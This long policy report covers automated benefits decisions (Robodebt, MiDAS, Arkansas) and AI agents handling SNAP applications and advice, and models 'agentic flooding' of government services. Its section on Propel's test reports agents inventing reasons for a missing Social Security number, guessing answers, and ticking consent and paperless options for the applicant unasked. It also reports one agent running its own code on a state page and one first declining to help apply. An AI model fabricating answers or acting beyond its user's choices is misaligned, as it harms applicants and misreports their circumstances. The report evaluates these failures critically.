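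Idaho also had to build a new budget system. It agreed to finish by 2020, and the judge later moved the deadline to 2022, but the system still wasn't ready in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. The court has appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the work. In 2023 it also ruled that Idaho couldn't keep the manual for a replacement assessment secret. The ACLU of Idaho says 20 states were using that assessment. Because a formula can take more than a decade to replace, an agency needs to have a way to return to its old method in place before it starts using a new one.

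Until 2016, visiting nurses in Arkansas had discretion to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid needed each week. The state then replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire. The program served about 8,000 people, and many lost hours although their health had not improved. The nurses could tell them little more than that a computer had made the decision. The software had mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, but this emerged only after legal aid lawyers sued. In 2018, a state judge threw out the rule behind the algorithm because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of it.

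### The norms these cases imply

An agency should have evidence about the particular person and period before it takes money away. A data mismatch or an unanswered letter can justify asking questions, but neither proves that the person owes money, let alone that they meant to cheat. Robodebt covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to account for wages from jobs they had left long before. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. The norm is weaker for a new application, because the applicant may be the only person who has the information. For example, it is reasonable to ask Jane Smith, the invented SNAP applicant, what she pays in rent.

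Claimants also need reasons they can check. A MiDAS questionnaire asked people whether they had lied but didn't tell them what the agency suspected. Even a stated reason may not help much, because someone who learns that a formula cut her budget when her "support score" fell still can't tell whether the score is right. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among the challenges that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 when they obtained at least some evidence about how the system had behaved, and one of 11 when they obtained none. Stewart warns that this doesn't show that the evidence caused the wins, since strong cases may attract better lawyers, who are then better at getting evidence. But the two Robodebt settlements fit the pattern. A notice should therefore give the facts used, where they came from and the rule applied,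 and outside experts should be able to examine the rules themselves, as the royal commission also recommended.

Staff must be able to overrule the software. The head of Michigan's overpayment collection unit testified that she had no power to stop collection, and her staff told callers who questioned the decision itself to hang up and dial another number. A consultant proposed that an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer. That would have pushed examiners with heavy caseloads to agree. A better standard would require that disagreeing with the software take no more effort than agreeing, and that someone count how often staff disagree.

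When one formula handles everyone, an error has to be corrected for everyone it affected, including those who never complain. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases. Claimants did not appeal another 62,784, and the state's reviewers later reversed about 70% of those. Fewer than one in ten of the accused had appealed. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works, which matters when a state such as Nevada reports no wrongful denials from its risk scores. An agency should check a random sample of decisions itself, set in advance an error rate at which it will switch the system off, and reopen every case that an error affected.

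### Manual administration fails people too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that officials working without it were also rushed and made mistakes. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had turned off automatic fraud decisions, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency decisions they reviewed. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the rate across all decisions was presumably lower. Still, federal reviewers found 17% of SNAP denials and terminations inaccurate in 2023, and those decisions predate the AI tools that states are now buying. Too little checking for fraud also costs money. After MiDAS, the Michigan agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reported.

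This argument counts against going back to paper, but it doesn't justify Robodebt. An overworked caseworker who misreads a payslip harms one household, and a colleague may read the next one correctly. Robodebt's income averaging produced the same kind of error for everyone with irregular work for four years. A formula's mistakes are easier to trace, though, once somebody looks. Australia could identify the people it had wronged because it had applied one calculation to all of them, whereas nobody can compile a list of the claimants whom tired officials turned away over the years. A new system should be compared with the measured error rate of the office it would change, counting wrongful denials as well as overpayments.

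The purpose of the automation also matters. US states renew Medicaid coverage from records they already hold, using data matching similar to the kind that produced false debts in Australia. A mistake in these renewals usually leaves someone covered a little too long. An agency could reasonably let software approve and renew benefits with light supervision, but demand much stronger evidence before letting it cut a payment or accuse anyone.

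### What changes with language models

None of these systems was a language-model agent. The judge in *Cahoo* called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The norms still apply to agents because they govern what an agency does to people, whatever software it uses. If an agent drafts a termination letter because a claimant hasn't replied, the agency is repeating part of what MiDAS did.

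A language model might have prevented some of the harm. It can read a claimant's note explaining that she confused gross and net pay, which MiDAS's multiple-choice logic ignored. An AI agent working for Cahoo could have monitored her online account and told her about the questionnaire before the deadline.

Other failures would be new, or at least harder to see. Anyone could notice that Idaho's letters lacked reasons, but a language model will write a fluent reason for any decision, whether or not it was the real one. Because a clear explanation isn't enough, a standard has to require the agency to record the evidence and the rule behind a decision when it decides, so that someone can compare the letter with the record.

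Finding the victims would be harder too. Robodebt's error was simple and consistent, so the same earnings always produced the same false debt. A language model might misread one bank statement and correctly read the next, or treat two people differently because one writes awkward English. It may also behave differently after its developer updates it, even if the agency hasn't changed any rules. Unless the agency has kept the inputs, the outputs and the version of the model, it may be unable to tell whose cases to reopen. MiDAS did at least mark its automated steps "batch," so the court could see that some supposedly human decisions had gone through in seconds, late at night.

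Agents also make many small choices before a decision is made. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an agent that compiles evidence is exercising discretion over what to include and how to present it. A caseworker with full power to overrule the agent's recommendation might still never see a payslip the agent left out. Agents can also take several consequential actions before a person notices, so an approval step at the end may come after the agent has already sent a document request or changed a record.

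Finally, claimants now have AI agents that can act for them, which no one in these cases had. MiDAS penalized people who did not reply, and an agent that answers every letter on time would remove that danger. But the agent could also tick the wrong box on the fraud questionnaire and wrongly admit fraud on its user's behalf.

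## How well do AI agents handle benefits tasks?

Language models now answer questions about SNAP much better than they did in 2024, though the best models still miss about a quarter of what experts want in an answer. There is less evidence about agents that fill in forms, and most of it comes from Propel's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, in which both agents entered statements the applicant had never made.

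### Filling in the form

Propel wanted to see how consumer agents would respond to an ordinary person's request for help, so it wrote plain prompts and used new accounts with memory and personalization turned off. The first prompt was "Apply for food stamps for me." ChatGPT started at once, then paused at the state website to ask whether the user wanted to sign in. Claude declined to apply, but agreed to help fill out the application when Propel rephrased the request. In a longer prompt, Propel gave the invented Jane Smith's name, address, date of birth, phone number, email address, rent, income, living situation and checking account balance, and told the agents to complete the application without submitting it.

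Both agents reached the official California and Florida websites and chose the right program, although neither site uses the words "food stamps." They went beyond the minimum application, as the sites recommend, and worked out a zip code missing from the prompt. ChatGPT asked the user to confirm the unit number in the address. When Propel asked Claude to pause, Claude warned that the site would time out after 15 minutes.

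They did less well at entering the nine facts. Both shortened the overlong phone number without asking, though Claude had identified exactly what was wrong and ChatGPT gave no sign of noticing the typo. Claude also had trouble with marital status, even though the prompt said "single" and both sites offered that option. When it couldn't work a dropdown menu in the Florida application, it ran its own code on the page. The page froze, and Propel had to start again.

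When the prompt lacked the answer to a question on the form, the agents usually guessed. Propel considers many of these guesses statistically reasonable, but an assumption that suits most applicants will be wrong for someone with unusual circumstances. That person may never learn that the question was on the form. The false answers about Smith's Social Security number seem to have had a different cause. Propel thinks the agents were trying to finish the job while avoiding sensitive data, so they invented a reason for leaving the number out.

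Both agents also signed Smith up for paperless communication. ChatGPT described this as the "eco-friendly" choice, and Claude took "paperless" to mean email notifications. An applicant who rarely checks her email could miss an interview notice because of this setting and lose the benefit. Smith should have made this choice herself, and she should also have been the one to accept the Statement of Understanding, which both agents ticked for her.

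Neither agent completed the full application within an hour without help. ChatGPT was slow and kept repeating steps after clicking the wrong things. It uploaded a bank statement without comparing it with the form. Claude pointed out that the balances on the statement and the form differed, but couldn't complete the upload.

Propel calls this an exploratory test, not a reproducible evaluation. It involved no real applicants. Propel reports no repeat runs, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT would ask about the unit number every time. Smith's case was also about as simple as SNAP cases get, with no children, no job and no irregular pay. Propel makes SNAP software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that general-purpose agents aren't ready but specialized ones could help millions of families. Still, the errors it describes are specific, and anyone with an account can try the same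 prompts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since April, so the problems with menus and uploads may already be out of date. Better models are less likely to fix the guessing, because Claude could detect the bad phone number and went ahead anyway. A faster agent that also guesses will finish a wrong form sooner. Propel published design principles for such agents in July 2026, after the test.

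### How small errors add up

A benefits application has many fields, so an agent can be very accurate on each one and still get many forms wrong. If an agent fills in each field correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes in different fields are independent, the chance that a form with *n* fields has no mistakes is *pⁿ*. The table gives results for a form with 40 fields. The last column assumes 100,000 applications, which is how many there would be if one in a hundred Muse account holders used the agent for a claim.

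| Accuracy per field | Forms with no errors | Forms with an error, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 87,000 |
| 99% | 67% | 33,000 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 3,900 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 400 |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because one misunderstanding can make several fields wrong. If an agent wrongly records Smith's roommate as part of her household, it may also get the household size, income and rent wrong. When errors cluster like this, more forms are error-free at the same average accuracy. With 40 fields at 99% accuracy each, the share of error-free forms could range from 60%, if no form had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell on the same forms. Assuming independence gives 67%, which is near the bottom of that range.

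Clustering can also make errors harder to catch. If a form misstates the household, the wrong answers will agree with one another, so a caseworker has less reason to question them. Errors can also cluster across applicants, since an agent that misreads one question on a state's form may misread it for everyone who uses that form.

Some fields are also harder than others. An agent that was perfect on 38 fields and 80% accurate on the other two would also average 99%, and would complete 64% of forms without an error. If the two hard fields were income and household membership, nearly all its errors would affect the benefit. Wrong answers about preferred language or alerts usually do less damage, but they lower the average by the same amount.

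A small trial can't show that an agent meets a standard's pass mark, whatever that mark is. To be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99.9% accurate per field, a tester would need to see about 3,000 fields, or 75 complete forms, without an error, and more if errors cluster. Propel supplied only nine facts. It also didn't measure how often people make mistakes when they fill in the same forms themselves, the comparison that matters most to an applicant deciding whether to use an agent.

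### Answering questions about the rules

Researchers have tested advice more thoroughly than form filling, because they can put the same question to dozens of models and compare the answers. In the summer of 2024, the Beeck Center at Georgetown University asked chatbots about SNAP and Medicaid rules in its *AI-Powered Rules as Code* experiments. Results were mixed, and the chatbots often risked confidently giving wrong information, according to the center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*.

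Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, from April 2025, used pairs of questions to test whether models knew that the rules differ between states. In one pair, the applicant has lost a job, has no income and has $10,000 in the bank. This person can't get SNAP in Texas, where every applicant faces a limit on savings, but can in California, where the vast majority of applicants face no such limit. Pairing the questions is useful because a model that always says no would pass the Texas question without knowing the state's rules. Newer models were not reliably better on that question. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash passed.

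Five months later, Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reported rapid progress on a similar question, which included the $10,000 but didn't name the state. Guarino wrote in a repost under the same title that about 45 models were tested. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the April test required a one-word answer, while a good answer to the September question explains that it depends on where the person lives. But each study tested only one rule, and a model can learn one well-known rule without getting better at the rest of SNAP.

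*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers much more of the program, with 459 scenarios across all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, written by the model evaluation company Vals AI. SNAP experts validated a list of criteria for each scenario, such as stating the right deadline or mentioning a required notice. A model's score is the share of criteria its answers meet on 230 of the scenarios. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1%. By October 12 Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9%.

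Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency could end up with worse advice after its supplier upgrades the model. Price doesn't reliably predict performance either. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 67.6% for three cents per test, close to what Claude Opus 4.8 scored for $1.89. Good advice can also be slow. Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per test.

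Vals AI found in June that conversation helped models far more than web search. On average, models scored 28% when they had to answer immediately without searching, 33% with search, 53% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58% with both. Conversation probably helps because the answer to most SNAP questions depends on facts that the person hasn't mentioned. But part of the gain may come from the test's setup, in which another model, GPT-5.5, plays the client. In the published sample, the client's briefing lists points that a good answer should cover. The client's own follow-up questions then raise some of these points, including the notice that the state must send, which a real applicant might not know to ask about.

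That sample conversation also illustrates why models fall short. The client asks how long unused SNAP benefits stay on her card after she loses eligibility in Missouri. Federal rules let a state cancel benefits either nine months after the card was last used or nine months after the benefits were issued. Missouri counts from the date of issue, but the model couldn't find this out because the rule isn't on the state's website and the state's policy memos are behind a password. It explained both options and told the client to plan for the stricter one. This is sensible advice, but an answer that doesn't identify Missouri's rule would lose marks. Vals AI's experts found that models generally struggled with local procedures, recent changes such as H.R.1's rules for immigrants, and questions that combine several rules.

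The scores have a sizable margin of error because another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, grades the answers. It agreed with human experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 answers that the experts passed and passed seven that they failed, so the published scores may be about six points too low. Claude Opus 4.7 also comes from the same developer as the two top-ranked models, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps between companies.

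Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models aren't yet a reliable source on SNAP and advises states to steer residents toward trusted sources instead. That conclusion is reasonable given a 77% score, since an error can make someone lose a month of food benefits. But many people ask a chatbot because they can't get through to the agency, and Vals AI notes that callers routinely wait more than an hour. The benchmark didn't score call center staff or other human advisers, so it can't show that the alternatives are better.

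### When a person passes on the advice

People who help others apply for benefits also find the rules difficult. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 workers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles that help people with SNAP and other programs. These advisers had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions from a set of 770 based on errors common in real SNAP cases. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

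The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models had generated the suggestions beforehand, and SNAP experts had checked them. The researchers varied the share that were correct, from 53% to 100%, so that the results would stay useful as models improve. Suggestions from the weakest chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) raised the advisers' scores by eight percentage points, and those from the best (96% to 100%) by 27 points, to 76%.

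Advisers using the best chatbots would therefore have done much better by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored only 65% with a chatbot that was always right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. But the advisers also trusted wrong suggestions too much. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had an incorrect suggestion, advisers got 38% right without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 19% with an incorrect one. They couldn't tell good chatbots from bad, as the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

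Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut the advisers' accuracy from 75% to 30%, while correct ones raised it only to 85%. These figures imply that a chatbot must be right about 81% of the time on easy questions to help more than it hurts. For hard questions the break-even point is only about 17%, because advisers do so badly alone. The calculation assumes that people follow suggestions equally often however accurate the chatbot is, which is roughly what the trial found. The figure for easy questions is rough because it rests on only four questions, but it suggests that a single accuracy score can fail to show that a chatbot makes staff worse at the things they already know.

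Real chatbots may be close to that line. The trial's model was a chatbot that the company Nava built for Los Angeles advisers. It got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form, but only 76% of a subset of 89 when it had to write its own answers, as it would in practice. It may do better on questions that people find easy, but a buyer would have to test this.

In some ways the trial overstates how useful chatbots are, and in others it understates what advisers can do. Participants didn't have to write prompts, and SNAP experts had helped select the best suggestions. But the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools they would normally have, and the advisers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third of them failed an attention check. Participants took about as long with a chatbot as without one, with a median of 37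 seconds per question against 38.

Applicants are even less equipped than advisers to judge an answer. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), Jo, Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had been refused SNAP at least once. Each tried a prototype chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state policy manual. Five of the ten accepted its answers without wanting to check them, although the researchers had warned them of possible errors, both in the prototype and during the interviews. Others said they would look for the official website or call the SNAP office, which is work a chatbot is meant to save them.

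The interviews also showed that trust depends on more than accuracy. One participant would have hesitated to give the chatbot a case number, though she regularly emailed such details to caseworkers. Another feared that AI would be more likely to deny people, while a third, who said a caseworker had lied in his file, expected it to be more neutral. The ten participants were volunteers from a Reddit forum, and nine had a college or professional degree, so they don't represent SNAP applicants as a whole. Even this group often took the answers on faith, so a disclaimer is weak protection for other applicants.

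### Testing the agencies' own tools

Agencies have deployed chatbots with much less testing than this. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) audited the chatbots that state unemployment agencies offer to claimants, with a separate audit of those that use generative AI. It examined the chatbots' capabilities, accuracy and possible failures, and found vulnerabilities in systems that had received almost no outside scrutiny. One state had claimed that its claims-processing system "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog within a month.

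The audit also raises the question of what these chatbots should be tested on. Agencies have usually let anyone give general guidance but reserved advice on a particular claim for civil servants. "How do I report part-time earnings?" calls for general guidance, whereas "Do I have to report the $200 I made last week?" calls for advice on a claim. A generative chatbot can answer both in the same conversation, so a test that covers only general questions misses the riskier questions claimants will ask. Ho and colleagues argue that proper evaluation is feasible because the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has already done it for its telephone help lines, including as it added automated help.

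Tools that check cases for errors are even harder to judge from public evidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal SNAP records to simulate a language model that compares a case file with the caseworker's entries and flags discrepancies before the state pays. Under the study's main assumptions, staff who used these flags with risk scores could cut payment errors at about a seventh of the cost of using risk scores alone. The savings come from showing reviewers where to look, so they don't have to search a risky case for an error that may not exist.

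However, the study assumed the flags' accuracy rather than measuring it. In the simulation, the model flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, 80% of its flags are right, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they look at. If a caseload contained 100 detectable errors, this would produce 100 flags, 20 of them false. Staff would spend 500 minutes on them and correct 64 errors. The cost advantage holds across a wide range of other assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood describes the effectiveness of generative AI at this task as "largely unproven." Comparing documents also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. The study is a good reason to run a trial, and states that already use flags, such as Michigan, could publish the accuracy figures that the study had to assume.

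### What published benchmarks leave out

An agency that wants to buy an agent may not be able to rely on existing benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. Under their criteria, which they derived from theories of public administration and automation, a benchmark should consist of meaningful tasks linked into a process, so that a mistake in one step carries over into the next. The tasks and data should be realistic, and the work should be specific to government or subject to the same legal demands. The results should include what the agent costs to run and how fairly it performs for different groups.

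The biggest gaps were in the last three of these. About 21% of the papers reported costs, only 1.9% reported fairness, and just one paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector. They covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none shows how an agent would handle a benefits claim.

The researchers labeled a sample of 54 papers by hand to refine a language model's instructions, then used the model to classify the papers. The model's labels agreed poorly with theirs on whether a benchmark tested a process. It labeled 27% of papers as doing so, compared with 9% for the researchers. This makes the individual percentages doubtful, but it strengthens the main finding that no benchmark qualified, because the model's labels were more lenient than the researchers'.

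The criteria are demanding, and a benchmark can be useful without meeting all of them. Public Benefits Bench uses realistic questions about a government program and reports costs, but it doesn't follow a claim from one step to the next or compare results for different groups of claimants. An agent could score well on it and still advise Spanish speakers less accurately than English speakers. Because Propel's trial followed a process, it showed an agent detecting a wrong phone number and then entering it on the form. A test with separate questions could have given that agent credit for spotting the error.

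## What happens when many applicants use agents at once?

Testing agents one at a time can't show what happens when thousands of people use them in the same month. Even an agent that never made a mistake would make claiming easier, and benefits offices would have to process the extra claims. In August 2026, Schmitz and colleagues named this problem "agentic flooding". They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service.

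The number of requests rises when, for example, an agent tells someone about a benefit she had never heard of. Requests become more complex when an agent turns a short complaint into a long legal argument. German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, have received AI-written submissions of more than 4,000 pages, which a limit of one appeal per person would not prevent.

Requests for public services have risen before when they became easier to make. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, residents filed 33% more reports. Claims management firms also profit from extra claims. They already file flight-delay and injury claims in bulk for a share of the payout, and agents would make each claim cheaper to file.

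### The 84 cases

To find out whether flooding is happening, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model search the web across 12 countries for government services that AI use might be straining. The model proposed 2,288 candidates. Further searches gathered evidence on most of them, and one of the researchers then decided which to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government source or reputable outsider who attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than one in 25 of those proposed, met all three criteria.

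Nine of the 84 concern benefits and social protection. More than nine matter to claimants, though, because the dataset counts the German social courts under justice and Brazil's temporary disability benefit under employment. In Brazil, some people have tried to get the benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. Some of the German courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

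In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, the main mechanism was that a language model wrote text with little effort from the person, who did everything else. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and half of cases showed both changes. The study found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. This is weak evidence that agents weren't doing so, because officials can recognize a chatbot's prose in a letter, but a form that an agent filled in looks like any other. The study also came out just before millions of people set up Muse accounts.

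The data can't show that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. The researchers collected only positive cases, so they can't say what share of services has a problem. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials and outsiders to have independently made the same mistake. But officials read the same news stories about AI, and an office with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI. The researchers could also have missed surges that AI did cause, because the third test excludes any surge that nobody has publicly connected to AI.

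UK benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, which says only that such increases might be due to AI. Appeals also rise when an agency makes more decisions, or worse ones. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many appellants used AI and how the number of refusals changed.

### How exposed is SNAP?

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors, which the table applies to SNAP. The first five may predict how likely flooding is, and the other eight may predict how much damage it would do.

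| Factor | Situation in SNAP | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What agents can do | They could fill in much of a form in April 2026, and models have since improved | Rising |
| 2. Who can get an agent | Chatbots that draft text are free, but the most capable agents cost money | Raises |
| 3. Design of the service | Online forms with mostly fixed fields, then a live interview | Lowers |
| 4. Effort of claiming | Documents, an interview and regular renewals | Raises |
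| 5. Value of a successful claim | Monthly food money for a household with little income | Raises |
| 6–9. Efficiency and flexibility of the service | Too few staff, and new ones are slow to train | Raises |
| 10. Rigid budgets and entitlements | States can't turn away eligible households, and now pay three-quarters of running costs | Raises |
| 11. Work the law requires | An interview, written notices, hearings and a 30-day deadline | Raises |
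| 12. Budgets that assume many won't claim | Washington has paid for all benefits, but many states will soon owe a share | Rising |
| 13. Cost of each success | Months of benefits, then another interview at renewal | Raises |

SNAP is therefore less likely to be flooded than a service that accepts letters of any length, but a surge would do more damage. The interview limits how far an agent can take a claim alone, but it is also the step with the least spare capacity. Filing requires so little information that an agent could start thousands of claims with little effort, and the state would have to offer an interview and reach a decision for each one.

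H.R.1 introduces a state share of benefit costs, so higher enrollment also creates a financial problem for states. If a state owes 10% of those costs, every eligible household that an agent helps to enroll adds to the state's bill. The UK could also face unexpected costs, because the Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit forecasts on how many people have claimed in the past.

The 13 factors come from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict flooding. They are more useful as a checklist than as a score. An agency can check most of them now, without forecasting how much agents will improve.

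### From a modest surge to a long wait

An office that can process 1,000 applications a week and normally receives 950 could absorb a rise of 5%. If applications rise by 15%, it receives about 1,092 a week, and its backlog grows by 92 every week. After half a year, about 2,400 applications are waiting. The table compares this with a surge in complexity, in which the number of applications stays the same but each takes 15% longer to process.

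| | Applications a week | Weekly capacity | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait before processing starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 950 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 15% more applications | 1,092 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 2.4 weeks |
| Each takes 15% longer | 950 | 870 | 2,100 | 2.4 weeks |
| Both | 1,092 | 870 | 5,800 | 6.7 weeks |

Longer processing causes as much delay as extra applications, and together they cause nearly three times as much as either alone. With only one of them, the wait is 2.4 weeks, which uses up 17 of the 30 days a state has to process a SNAP application. That leaves 13 days for the interview, the documents and the decision, and the applicant is entitled to at least ten of those days to find documents. With both, the 30-day deadline passes before anyone opens the file.

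Backlogs also outlast the surges that cause them. If applications fell back to 950 a week after half a year, the office could clear only 50 backlogged applications a week and would need another 48 weeks to catch up. Britain's employment tribunals are an extreme example of such a delay. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman 2026) reports that complaints against employers rose 39% in the year to March 2026 and that tribunals are now scheduling hearings for 2029.

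Good agents could prevent the backlog in this example by submitting complete, consistent applications. If those applications took 8.5% less time to process on average, the office could process all 1,092. An agent that guesses at answers adds to the backlog, because a caseworker has to find and correct each guess.

### When the phone line is the bottleneck

Missouri shows what congestion can do to SNAP applicants even without AI. The state has permission not to schedule interviews, so applicants must call and complete one within 30 days. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, because the phone lines were so busy that people couldn't complete the interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that this violated applicants' right to due process. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the queue using call records disclosed in that case.

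The records cover four call centers from late 2021 to the end of 2023. On average, callers gave up on 54.5% of calls before reaching anyone. One plaintiff dialed ten times in three days. If everyone who gave up kept calling, with the same chance of success each time, the line would receive an average of 2.2 calls for every person trying to get through.

In Daw and colleagues' model, a caller who hangs up may redial within hours, try again days later or never call back, which counts as a procedural denial. A caller who gets through may still have to call again, for example because the caseworker asked for a pay stub, and anyone who gets benefits eventually calls back to renew them. One of the call centers had 52 staff, who spent about 22 minutes on each call, so they could complete around 1,280 calls in a nine-hour day, but the center received about 2,900. Daw and colleagues estimate that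 only about 620 of those came from people newly seeking benefits, and the rest were redials, follow-ups and renewals.

Standard staffing formulas leave out most of this because they treat callers who hang up as gone for good. For the same call center, the standard formula gives 125 as the number of staff needed to bring the average wait below one minute, while the model with redials gives 194. An agency that used the standard formula to plan for a surge could hire many people and still have jammed lines.

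Shorter calls can reduce the need to hire. Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues estimate that the state could reach the same target with 50 more staff if calls took half as long, or with none if they took a quarter as long. Shortening calls that much without losing accuracy would be very difficult. Less frequent renewals would also help because fewer people would have to call, but they might require a change in federal policy.

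These estimates are better for comparing options than for predicting exact waits, because the state's records don't show who redials and the researchers had to assume how often and how soon people call back. The records don't cover agents either, but the model can be used to infer how agents could change the queue. A voice agent can wait on hold all day without giving up. This helps its user, but when staff are already answering as many calls as they can, the agent takes a place that someone else would have had, so people without an agent would wait longer and give up more often. An agent that redials every few minutes would also inflate the call count, making it harder for managers to tell how many people need an interview.

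### Which responses are fast, and whom do they shut out?

In 56% of the cases in the flooding dataset, governments responded explicitly to the surge. They brought in AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14 (for example, by adding a fee or an extra form) and redesigned part of the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation.

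| Response | Speed | People it tends to shut out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if a payment system exists | People with little money | Illegal for welfare applications in many jurisdictions |
| In-person steps | Fast | Disabled people, carers, shift workers and people far from an office | Uses scarce staff time |
| Rate limits | Fast if the agency can recognize repeat applicants | People who must reapply after a paperwork denial | Doesn't reduce complexity |
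| Blocking agents or closing online channels | Fast | People who rely on an agent or can't easily call or visit | Agents may get around the block |
| Redesign | Months for small changes, years for large ones | People whose circumstances don't fit the data | Needs money and often new law |
| AI in processing | Fairly fast for single steps | People with unusual cases that the software misreads | Legal limits on automated decisions |

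Schmitz and colleagues think these responses would probably contain most flooding and that services are unlikely to collapse. However, they didn't measure how well governments' responses worked in their 84 cases. Friction has reduced demand in the past, but a fall in applications doesn't show that the right people stopped applying.

Friction can even favor people who use agents. Suppose that agents have caused a surge in applications, and that 292 of the 1,092 weekly applications come through agents while 800 come from people working alone. The office adds another page of questions to bring the total down to 1,000. The agents answer the extra questions, so all 92 people who give up are among those without an agent.

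Steps that an agent can't do for its user avoid this problem, but there may soon be few of them. Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, expects that putting humans back into the process will help for a few months at most, because AI can already hold conversations by phone and video. He notes that banning AI from these calls would also be hard to justify, since a disabled person might reasonably need its help. In-person visits would still work, but they are among the hardest steps for many people on benefits. He also predicts that governments will protect themselves from automatic appeals with fees or other hurdles, and that people with good cases will suffer. In SNAP, such hurdles would weaken the main way for an applicant to correct a wrongful denial.

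Cutting benefits or narrowing eligibility would reduce demand no matter how capable agents become. But these changes usually need legislative approval, and they take money from people who did nothing to cause the surge.

Redesigning benefits can reduce the work without reducing the number of people who get help. *When AI floods government services*, from TNO Vector at the Dutch research organization TNO, points out that some benefits need no application if the government pays eligible people automatically. Medicaid already renews many people's coverage automatically. Loosemore also favors offers that people only have to confirm or correct, but he warns that software needs exact rules, which leave officials less room to consider unusual circumstances. SNAP would be hard to convert fully because who counts as one household depends partly on who buys and cooks food together, and no government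 database records that.

Smaller changes can come sooner. In a Los Angeles field experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, letting applicants choose when to call for an interview raised approvals by 6%. Missouri did the same with disastrous results, so this flexibility helps only if someone answers the calls. In Boulder County, Colorado, people reminded about flexible interviews by text message were 10% more likely to complete one than people reminded by mail.

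Using AI to process claims is attractive because it could scale with demand. So far, governments in the dataset have mostly used it for single steps, such as sorting consultation responses or detecting fake medical certificates. In SNAP it could shorten document checks, but it can't replace the public employees who conduct interviews. The savings may also be smaller than governments hope. *L'IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?* (Guillaud, 2026) summarizes an argument from The Economist that citizens and the state are in an AI arms race that the state may not win. If applicants' agents write longer submissions because agencies' agents can read them, both sides pay for more software without getting better decisions.

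When an agency can't serve everyone promptly, it can still choose openly who goes first. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic technology charity mySociety, argues for rationing by criteria that fit the purpose of the service, so that people with more resources aren't served first by default. SNAP already has such a rule in its seven-day deadline for households that qualify for expedited service. mySociety also recommends turning one person's gain into a benefit for others. If 50 appeals reveal the same mistake in a state's income calculation, the state could correct it for everyone and prevent further appeals over it.

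### When more claims are a success

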